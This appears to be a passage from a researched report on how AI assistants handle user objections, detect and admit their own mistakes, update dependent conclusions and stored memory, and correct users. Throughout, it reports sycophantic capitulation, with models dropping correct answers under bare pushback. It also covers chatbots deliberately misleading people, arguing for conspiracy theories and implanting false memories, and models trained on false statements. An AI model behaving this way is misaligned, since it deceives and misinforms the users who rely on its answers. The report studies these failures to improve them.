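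*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content, such as "Are you sure?", made models abandon correct answers. Neither these challenges nor repeating the question corrected wrong answers. If that holds generally, a change of answer after a bare objection is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, and users who ask "Are you sure?" to check an answer may only make the answer worse.

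Telling a model to stand firm can help, but it may also lead the model to dismiss users who are right. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a false belief stated by the user lowered the share of correct answers by up to 5.2 percentage points. An instruction against sycophancy raised it by up to 7.2 points for one model, Qwen. The user's belief was always false in that comparison, so a model that simply ignored users would also have improved. Kumar and Chopra make a similar point about sources and recommend also testing whether models use correct evidence, an approach discussed later under testing.

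### How much an objection should count

An assistant avoids both failures by changing its answer in proportion to new evidence, not to how much the user insists. Even an objection with no argument is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure of an answer, and that users object to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 such answers, users would object to 95 of the 950 right ones and 25 of the 50 wrong ones. Since 95 of those 120 objections are to right answers, the assistant should still be about 79% sure when a user objects without giving a reason.

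The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 95% chance that the answer is right is odds of 19 to 1. An objection multiplies these odds by *r* / *w*, where *r* is the share of right answers that users object to and *w* is the share of wrong answers that they object to. Here *r* / *w* is one fifth, so the odds fall to 3.8 to 1, a 79% chance that the answer is right.

That justifies checking the answer again, but not abandoning it. Suppose a recheck confirms 95% of right answers and catches 80% of wrong ones. The table compares three policies for handling the 120 objections. It generously assumes that an assistant that gives up a wrong answer always replaces it with the right one.

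| Policy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers kept | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Never change | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Recheck, then decide | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If the recheck confirms the answer, the assistant can return to about 95% confidence. If the recheck contradicts the answer, confidence drops to 19% and the assistant should change its mind.

**Repetition.** A second identical objection shouldn't count as much as the first. If the assistant divided its odds of being right by five each time, its confidence would fall from 79% to 43% and then to 13%, so three objections would be enough to make it abandon a right answer. But users who have objected once will probably object again, whether they are right or wrong. If right and mistaken users repeat themselves equally often, the repetition adds no evidence and confidence should stay at 79%. Perhaps mistaken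 users are a little more likely to accept the explanation, so that 60% of them repeat the objection, compared with 80% of users who are right. Confidence should then fall to 74%. Models often move much further than this. Northeastern University's *The AI industry has a problem* reports that researchers there found language models rush to conform their beliefs to the user's, which makes errors of rationality more likely.

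How sure an assistant should be after an objection also depends on how sure it was before. With the same objection rates, an assistant that was only 60% sure should drop to 23%, and any answer that began below about 83% should end up more likely wrong than right. Corrections of mistaken premises can start below that level. In the earlier example, even a checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of sound questions was right in about 81% of its corrections. If a corrected user objected, the chance that the correction was right would fall to about 46%. An assistant with a mediocre checker therefore has good reason to listen to objections, and one that overestimates its accuracy will dismiss too many.

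How much an objection should lower an assistant's confidence also depends on what the objection is about. When an assistant corrects a belief the user has just stated, the user will often object even if the correction is right. If users object to 40% of right corrections and 60% of wrong ones, an assistant that was 95% sure before the objection should still be about 93% sure after it. An objection should count for more when the user knows more about the subject than the assistant could. For example, people rarely deny a true statement about which medicine they take. If they object to 2% of true statements and 90% of false ones, a single "no" should lower the assistant's confidence from 95% to about 30%.

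These rates are made up for illustration, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones from conversations. An assistant doesn't need to do the arithmetic in every chat, but it should recheck its correction when a user objects without giving a reason, give little extra weight to a repeat of the same objection, and treat a specific fact or argument as something that could settle the question.

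### Holding or changing the answer

The first thing to work out is what the objection adds. Suppose an assistant has said that traffic lights never detect cars by weight and that the sensors in the road detect metal. The user could object in several ways:

| Objection | What it adds | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it's weight. Everybody knows that." | Only disagreement | Nothing, if a recheck agrees |
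| "I'm a traffic engineer, and it's weight." | A stronger reason to recheck, but no fact about the sensors | Nothing yet; the assistant can ask which system the user has worked with |
| "My car sets off the light, but my motorcycle doesn't." | A real observation, which metal detection also explains | The explanation, which should now cover motorcycles |
| "Some early traffic lights had pressure plates." | A true fact that contradicts "never" | The claim about all traffic lights, but not the one about modern sensors |

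The assistant should then recheck the disputed point in a different way from how it first reached its answer, such as by running a search, redoing a calculation by another method or opening the document the user mentions. *Not One Belief* suggests that asking the model the same question again is not enough. If the user cites a source, the assistant should find out who published it and whether it contains the claim, because Kumar and Chopra's results show how much a source's label alone can sway a model. If the assistant can't open the source, it can say so and explain what the source would have to show.

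Models are worse at weighing the evidence from a recheck than at recalling facts. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that models in the UNESCO study were right only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether a piece of evidence supported or refuted a scientific claim. The recheck in the calculation above was more reliable than that. When the evidence is hard to interpret and a mistake would have serious consequences, an assistant should be more willing to leave the question open or refer the user to an expert.

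Next, the assistant should change only what the evidence affects. The pressure plates don't make the user right about the traffic light outside their house, and refusing to admit that they existed would be just as wrong. A good reply says what has changed, what hasn't, and why:

> You're right that some early traffic lights used pressure plates, so I was wrong to say they never detect weight. But most sensors buried in the road today are wire loops that detect metal. A motorcycle can fail to set one off because it has less metal near the loop, so your observation doesn't show that the sensor detects weight.

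If the assistant gives its reason for changing a disputed answer, the user can see whether it has found new evidence or merely backed down. A reply such as "You make a good point, it can depend" would not tell them which. The assistant should need evidence to soften an answer, just as it does to reverse one, or it will concede the whole point a little at a time. If the objection defeats only one of the reasons for the answer, the assistant still has to check whether the other reasons are enough to support it. The next section covers this problem and errors that the assistant discovers for itself.

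An assistant should respond to a user's anger or disappointment, but neither is evidence that the user is right. When Sargent, in a dispute about traffic lights, told GPT-6 that he was getting frustrated and that it should just admit he was right, it apologised for the back and forth and added, "I don't want to mislead you just to agree with you." This acknowledged his frustration without changing the answer. Developers may find it hard to train models to strike this balance. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. But adding one sympathetic sentence is a much smaller change than retraining a model, and it need not lead to more errors.

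Finally, the assistant needs a way to stop. Each further round bores the user and, judging by *SPINE*, gives the model another chance to give in. One explanation and one reply to the objection are usually enough. If the user then repeats the claim with nothing new, the assistant can state the disagreement once, say what would change its answer, and return to whatever the user was trying to do:

> I still think the sensor detects metal, and we may have to disagree about that. A manual or a page from your local traffic authority describing a weight sensor at that junction would change my mind. Stopping directly over the edge of the loop, where you can often see a line cut into the road, may help the sensor detect your motorcycle.

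This doesn't ask the user to concede, and the advice is useful even to someone who still believes in weight sensors. When acting on the false belief could hurt someone, the assistant can stop arguing but shouldn't help with a plan that depends on the belief. For example, if a user keeps insisting that antibiotics cure flu, the assistant doesn't need to explain a fifth time why they don't, but it still shouldn't provide a dosing schedule. If the user returns the next day with a test result showing a bacterial infection, the assistant should reconsider the question because the result is new evidence.

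## How a model finds, admits and carries through its own errors

Users don't object to some wrong answers, often because they can't tell they are wrong. Suppose someone uploads a lease and asks an assistant for help with a monthly budget. The rent is £950, but the assistant misreads it as £850. The user earns £2,400 a month and spends £1,200 on other things, so the assistant calculates that £350 is left. It says the user can afford a £200 loan repayment, and that saving the other £150 a month will pay for a £900 holiday in six months. It also drafts an email to the landlord that gives the rent as £850, and saves that figure for future conversations.

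To fix this, the assistant has to find the error, admit it, and update everything that depended on the wrong rent. With the right rent, the user has £250 left each month. They can still afford the loan, but saving for the holiday will take 18 months. An assistant can fail at any of these steps even if it could manage the others. It may know enough to spot the mistake but never check, or it may apologise for getting the rent wrong but leave the holiday estimate at six months.

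### Finding the error

In 2023, language models seemed unable to find errors in their own reasoning just by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

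Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same kind of review, but the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so its score can't fall. When Huang and colleagues allowed this help, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models' main weakness was judging whether an answer was right.

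Newer models are better at correcting themselves, particularly when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on logic puzzles, expert questions and word games. Reviewing their answers raised the models' average score on every benchmark. The gains were most consistent on a puzzle in which the model must set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Solutions to this puzzle are hard to find but easy to check, and reviewing removed about two-thirds of the errors while changing a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

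Gains were small on expert questions, which are much harder to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4% on one set, because it corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. It had apparently treated the request to review a clue as a request for a different one.

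Some of these gains may come from the extra computation. Stav and colleagues did not compare a second look with taking the most common of several fresh answers. In the 2023 study, taking the most common answer scored 88.2% on school maths, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the same model, when each method used nine responses.

Whether a second look pays off also depends on how good the first answers are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the errors that revision repairs from the right answers that it spoils. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the second look repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

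change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

The second look therefore helps only if *r* / *h* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). A model that is right half the time benefits whenever it repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, its repair rate has to be more than 19 times its spoiling rate. For the same reason, most corrections of users are wrong when most of their premises are sound.

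In one of Zhang's tests, Llama 3.1 70B answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and was right 89% of the time. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones, but there were so many more right answers that it spoiled 159 and corrected 122. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang also tried five ways of asking for a revision with 11 models on the same yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while pressing the model to switch its answer spoiled more answers than it corrected.

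An assistant could avoid some of this damage by revising only when its first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to decide when to revise, with mixed results. One raised Qwen2.5 7B from 80.8% to 86.0% on the yes-or-no questions, where revising every answer would have lowered it to 72.3%. Another blocked every useful revision on a causal reasoning task, which left a model at 56.1% when always revising would have brought it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

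### Errors the model would catch in someone else's work

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) demonstrated this by planting identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer was 3. The model explained that the sum was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model stopped there and left 3 as the final answer.

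Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is the model's own has a blind spot of two-thirds. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that did not reason before replying, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

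Training is the likely cause, because developers usually teach models with polished answers. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, at least half of the examples contained no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets shrank its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error shrank the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

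Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of planted errors with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Most leading assistants now reason before answering difficult questions, so this weakness matters less than it did. It may still affect products that switch reasoning off to save time or money.

The 64.5% compares how well models recovered from the same errors in the two positions. It is not the share of real errors that models miss, because Tsui planted the errors, which ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to mistakes in multi-step maths solutions. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made naturally when those errors were presented as someone else's. They had missed all of these errors the first time, so changing the apparent author helped a little.

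For those, the assistant needs information that it didn't use the first time. It can run the code, repeat a calculation with a calculator, or open the source again. Huang and colleagues classed tools like these as outside feedback, so their negative result does not apply to a model that uses them. The tool has to test the doubtful step, though. In the budget example, a calculator would confirm that £2,400 minus £850 and £1,200 leaves £350, but only the lease would reveal the error.

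### Why a model stands by an answer it could recognise as wrong

An admission is a model's statement that its earlier answer was wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies admissions that models make without prompting from the user. The paper calls these retractions and counts them whether or not the model then gives the right answer.

To find suitable cases, Yang and Jia asked questions that models often get wrong. Some asked for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. Others named a parent and asked for their more famous child. One model answered the New York question with Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They then asked separate questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born, and kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. This gave them good evidence that the model knew enough to reject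 each wrong answer they kept. Finally, they put the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rarely admitted the error. Llama 3.1 8B did best, taking back 26% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions and 15% of those about celebrities' families. Olmo 2 7B took back 13% and 1.5%, respectively.

A model that doesn't admit a wrong answer might register the error and fail to say so, or it might treat the answer as right while writing it, despite having the facts to reject it. To tell these apart, Yang and Jia trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on 2,400 general-knowledge questions with answers, half of them wrong. The probes learned to distinguish activations that followed right answers from those that followed wrong ones. Yang and Jia then used the probes' scores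 on new answers to measure what the model "believed" at that moment.

The probe's scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, but they were much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. If the models had registered their errors without admitting them, the probe should have given the wrong answers low scores. This supports the second explanation, that the models mostly failed to admit errors because they were treating the answers as correct while writing them.

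A model can know where Clinton was born and still treat her name as a right answer, because a question about New York politicians can bring up her name through her years as a senator for the state without bringing up her birthplace. Llama often had no chance to retrieve the missing fact, since it ended its reply immediately after the name in 74% of the two-condition cases. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the name, so that the model had to say more about the person, it admitted 57% of its errors instead of 26%. The same change didn't help with the celebrity questions, where the rate stayed at about 14%.

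Yang and Jia also changed the activations directly, using the average difference between activations after right and wrong answers. Pushing the models towards "wrong" made them take back more than 70% of all their answers, and pushing them towards "right" reduced this almost to zero. The internal signal therefore helps cause admissions. "Belief" is still a convenient shorthand for this signal, since the experiments show only what it does.

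Making a model more likely to admit errors doesn't make it better at recognising them. With the added "is", pushing Llama towards "wrong" made it take back 97% of its wrong answers, but about half of the answers it took back were right. Yang and Jia got better results by training Llama to add "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" as appropriate, after which it admitted 85% of its errors on the two-condition questions. The probe's scores also matched the facts more closely after training, which suggests that the model had learned more than a phrase.

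After this training, though, the share of Llama's admissions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. About half the answers in the test were right, which implies that the trained model took back about 24% of its right answers, compared with 3% before. If an assistant that was right 95% of the time behaved this way, only about one in six of its admissions would be justified. Real questions differ from the ones in the test, so the exact figure wouldn't apply to them, but developers need to count false admissions as well as missed ones. Yang and Jia also tried a more selective method. They used a separate probe to judge whether each answer was right, and pushed the model only if the answer seemed wrong. Llama then took back 74% of its errors, and 81% of its admissions were justified.

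Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because those often interrupt themselves with remarks such as "Wait, no". Their low rates therefore don't describe current assistants. Their explanation also doesn't cover every failure to admit an error. When DeepSeek gave in to the user about traffic lights in *SPINE*, it had the right answer available but didn't give it. More checking would help a model that hasn't detected its error, but one that has found the right answer and doesn't give it needs training not to give in to the user.

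### Working out what still follows

After an assistant withdraws a claim, it has to decide which of the conclusions it drew from that claim to keep. It should keep those that follow from the remaining evidence. An answer may still be right even if the first reason given for it has been withdrawn. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, apply this principle by recording the reasons for each conclusion and dropping it only when none of those reasons still holds.

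*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether language models follow the same principle. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

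Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all gave the right answer at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing tests, one on tracking events in a short story and two on logical deduction. The table gives average accuracy before and after the withdrawal, first for immediate answers and then for answers with a brief written reason.

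| Task | Before | Should stay, immediate | Should change, immediate | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Events in a story (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

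On three of the four tasks, the models did worse when the answer should have stayed the same. The story task showed the opposite pattern for immediate answers, so models commonly, but not always, give up too much. Models also differed widely. In the fine-tuning experiments, Qwen3 14B initially kept B in only 17% of the cases where it should have, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 91%.

Some of the written reasons show a model mistaking the loss of an advantage for a disqualification. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, the model sometimes left that candidate out and picked the better of the other two. The repeated question may have encouraged this, because people seldom ask the same thing twice if they expect the same answer. That would fit the finding in *Not One Belief* that "Are you sure?" can make models drop correct answers.

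Writing a brief reason raised accuracy on the cases that should stay the same by 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the task. Instructions helped much less. In five of the models, an instruction to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy on these cases by an average of 3.2 points, with a gain of 8.6 points on the candidate task and a slight drop on one of the logic tasks.

After Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the candidate task, all five kept B at least 98.8% of the time when they should have. But on the other three tasks, the same training improved results on the matching cases by only 2 to 6 points on average. The models may have learned more about solving this type of puzzle than about reconsidering evidence in general.

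The largest of the ten models had 32 billion parameters, so leading assistants would probably find the candidate puzzle easy. Real work is harder because nobody lists the evidence or points out which conclusion to reconsider. In the budget example, an assistant that gave up too many conclusions would say the loan was no longer affordable because the rent had been wrong. One that gave up too few would leave the holiday at six months.

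### How this differs from continued influence in people

The models' behaviour looks like the reverse of the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert's readers kept relying on the paint and gas in their reasoning after the correction, whereas the models often abandoned an answer that was still right. Both the readers and the models would have done better to start again from the evidence that remained.

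But the experiments tested different situations. In the warehouse story, the correction removed the paint and gas, so readers should have stopped relying on them. The closest match among the candidate puzzles is the version in which the answer should change, and the models got that version right 93.1% of the time. The warehouse experiment had no version in which the original conclusion remained right for another reason, and Park and colleagues did not give their puzzles to people. The two studies therefore can't show that people generally keep conclusions too long and models abandon them too soon. The readers also had to answer from memory after an unrelated task, while the models still had all the evidence available.

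Models that learn a falsehood during training are a closer parallel. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. They then tested the models with direct questions and with a game. In the game, the model answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards.

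In one experiment, models that had learned falsehoods were trained further on the true statements. They then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game they led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random. Models that had received the same correction but had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4%. As in the warehouse experiments, direct questions did not reveal a problem that appeared when the models had to use the knowledge.

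People who show continued influence reason sensibly from a false claim, but the corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and their other mistakes had little to do with it. Their answers to the game's questions had become close to guesswork, which looks more like a damaged skill than a lingering belief. The experiment used a single base model and three training runs. When Tian and Rizoiu mixed the false statements with true ones instead of replacing them, the models kept most of their ability to play after the correction. These results are a warning for developers who correct a model by retraining it, but they don't apply to corrections made during a conversation.

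### Old errors in long conversations and stored memory

The wrong statement usually stays in the conversation's context, and an assistant with memory may also have saved it as a note. When the topic comes up again, the assistant has to work out which version is current.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested a similar skill with 400 scenarios hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (roughly 100,000 words). In each scenario, the user later says something that makes an earlier fact out of date without mentioning that fact. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later says they have broken a leg. The researchers asked about the change in three ways: directly (does the user still cycle to work?), through a request that depended on it (suggest a commute for this week), and through a request that assumed the old fact (since the user cycles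 every day, plan the bike's maintenance).

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing systems, with 55.2% overall. On the easier scenarios, where the old and new statements concern the same fact, it was right on 92% of the direct questions and 71% of the requests, but only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. A model can evidently recognise that a fact is out of date and still use it, especially when the user's wording assumes it is true.

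These scores date from May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The benchmark also tests unannounced changes in users' lives, not errors by the assistant. An explicit correction such as "the rent is £950, not £850" should be easier to follow. Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lives in Portland later mentions dry heat and a scorpion in their boot, which is supposed to show that they have moved, but they might be on holiday.

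Memory systems, which save notes from conversations and search them later, didn't reliably help. Chao and colleagues examined one such system, LightMem, and found that it usually retrieved the new information but seldom used it to invalidate the old. When new information arrived, the matching old note was among the first three search results 60.5% of the time, yet LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. They then built a system that decides whether old notes still hold as soon as new information arrives. With the same language model, GPT-4o mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the same team designed both the test and the system.

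Leaving an old note beside a new one can do harm even if the new one comes first. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and then asked for the current one. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old one was usually still among them. One of the two language models that read the results answered less accurately when they were sorted by date.

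Murshed also isolated the effect of outdated notes by comparing two methods that always put the same note first. One kept every version, and the other removed outdated ones. When the notes showed no dates, removing the old versions raised the two language models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points. To remove them, a system has to recognise that two notes are about the same thing. Matching full names put the current version first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% of the time when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

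When an assistant replaces a note, it may also need to revise other notes that depend on it. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the assistant should also reconsider saved restaurant suggestions and assumptions about the commute. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a system that tracks these dependencies. It marks the replaced note as superseded, marks a claim that relied on it as needing verification, and keeps a decision based on that claim, but only as history. It doesn't delete anything, since the user may later ask where they used to live.

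"Needs verification" is a sensible label because a claim can lose one reason and still be right, as with candidate B. The evidence that following the links improves answers is thin so far. Without this step, PACMI's errors rose from 3 to 11 on a test of 300 questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human annotators also supplied the links, whereas an ordinary assistant would have to record which notes it had used for each conclusion.

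### A checklist for correcting an earlier error

These steps combine the findings above. No study has tested the whole sequence, and how to word the admission is a separate question.

1. Locate the error. The assistant should trace the problem back to the first wrong statement and check it against the source. For the budget, this means opening the lease, which gives the rent as £950. It should also check anything else it took from the lease, since it may have misread more than one figure.

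2. Recompute from what remains. The assistant should redo the work with the right figure and write out the steps, without assuming that each conclusion must change or must stay. The user now has £250 left each month. They can still afford the £200 repayment, but only £50 remains for the holiday, which will take 18 months to save for.

3. Revise every later result that used the error. Searching the conversation for "850" would find the email but miss the £350, the £150 and the six months. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem in models trained on posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Of 15 answers that repeated the arrest story, only seven gave the posts' figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the rest. The assistant should follow the calculation forward from the rent, and recheck any result if it isn't sure whether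 the rent affected it.

4. Update files and memory. The assistant should correct the budget and the draft email, then replace the saved note with one that is clear on its own, such as "Rent under the current lease: £950 a month". If it needs to keep the old figure as a record, it should mark it as replaced and leave it out of searches for the current rent. If the user has already sent the email, the assistant can't fix that copy, so it should point out the wrong figure and offer to draft a correction to the landlord.

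## Telling the user that an earlier answer was wrong

Once an assistant has found its mistake and worked out what depends on it, it has to tell the user. Someone who has planned around a rent of £850 needs to stop using that figure, and needs a realistic idea of how far to rely on the assistant's next answer. An admission can achieve only one of these. The user might accept the new rent but stop trusting the assistant altogether, or forgive it so readily that they never check another figure.

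### Who should correct the mistake

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's error. In the study, 120 adults each spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. Drew made small talk about topics such as favourite dishes, then turned to health and falsely claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim, and the small talk resumed. Finally, a third of them got a correction from Drew, a third from a webpage, and a third from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

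The table shows how far belief in the false claim fell and how participants rated Drew afterwards, all on seven-point scales.

| Who corrected Drew | Average drop in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief fell by similar amounts in the three groups, but people trusted Drew more and thought it more expert when it had corrected itself. Some took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, whereas one participant in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

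Sen and Lee conclude that all three corrections worked equally well, but their study was too small to establish that. The degrees of freedom they report imply that they analysed 102 people, or about 34 per group. By a rough calculation from the published averages, Drew's correction could have lowered belief by anywhere from a full point less than Dr. Kerry's to more than half a point more. The study also had no uncorrected group, so some of the drop, though probably not much, may have come from asking people the same question twice. Nobody answered again days later, so the study can't show whether the corrections lasted.

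The result on trust has a different weakness. People trusted Drew more after a self-correction than after an outside correction, and Sen and Lee say that self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. But Drew made a mistake in every group, and they report no ratings from before the mistake. The study therefore doesn't show how trust after either kind of correction compares with trust when Drew had made no mistake.

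Participants who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew did the correcting. Sen and Lee therefore recommend building rapport as groundwork for later corrections. Their recommendation relies heavily on a modest correlation (0.38) in one small group. People who open up to a chatbot may be more willing to accept whatever it tells them, in which case rapport would make its errors more convincing too. An assistant doesn't need to make small talk before it corrects a mistake.

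An assistant should admit its own error rather than leave the user to discover it on a help page. It can cite an outside source in the same message so the user can check the new answer.

### Undoing a persuasive mistake

Drew made its false claim in a short chat about health, but an assistant can also argue for a falsehood at length. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction could undo the effect of such an argument. Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with some of them and against it with the others.

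In the first experiment, a version of the model without its usual safeguards argued for the theory and raised belief in it by 13.7 points out of 100. These participants then read that the AI might have misled them and answered questions to check that they had understood. In a second chat, the model used a transcript of the first to rebut its false claims point by point. Belief fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. (The figures don't quite add up, presumably because they come from different statistical models.) The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and had similar results. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 14.6, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

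The misleading conversation may have had a lasting effect even though the participants who were later corrected ended below their starting level. Participants who heard only the arguments against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. The researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so those whom the model misled and then corrected apparently ended up believing their theories about 6 to 10 points more than those it never misled. The continued influence of the misleading conversation could explain this gap, but so could a difference in how the model argued, because it tried to refute the whole theory with the group it never misled and to rebut particular claims with the group it corrected.

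It is also unclear how much the disclosure contributed, since everyone the model had misled received it along with the rebuttal. Learning that the model had deceived them may have given people a reason to discount everything it had told them. It may also have shown them which answer the researchers hoped to see.

A general warning seems to do little by itself. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but had no detectable effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

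The rebuttal probably accounted for most of the correction in the conspiracy experiments. Johnson and Seifert's readers also learned that a claim was false, but they went on using it when they had nothing to put in its place. The banner is a less direct comparison because it described only what the chatbot might do, whereas people in the conspiracy experiments learned that a model had made false claims to them. Judging one's own behaviour is also different from judging a fact. To test the rebuttal's role, researchers would need to give some people only the disclosure and others only the rebuttal.

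Costello and colleagues took the final ratings straight after the correction and report no later test. Participants had held the new beliefs for only minutes and had no time to act on them, whereas a user may have relied on an assistant's wrong answer for weeks before seeing the correction.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, but it still raised belief by 4.8 points, partly by presenting true facts selectively. An assistant may therefore have to admit that an answer was misleading even though every sentence in it was true. For example, if it had answered the question about antibiotics for flu by naming the drug with the shortest course, it would need to correct the impression that the drug would help.

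Users can also mix an assistant's errors into what they remember from other sources. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then discussed it with a chatbot that included false details among the true ones. When asked what the article had said, this group recalled more false details than any other, including people who had read a misleading summary. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the group also recalled the fewest true details and was less confident in its memories.

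The chatbot misled people on purpose, and the test came immediately afterwards. But *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), an earlier experiment on witness interviews, found that the number of false memories was about the same a week later. When one witness wrongly thought that some robbers had arrived by car, the chatbot confirmed the mistake and explained why the detail was important.

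A user who misremembers seeing the assistant's false rent figure of £850 in the lease may not be convinced by "I was wrong about the rent". The assistant should therefore say that the figure came from its own earlier answer, as well as give the right one.

### How much trust should survive

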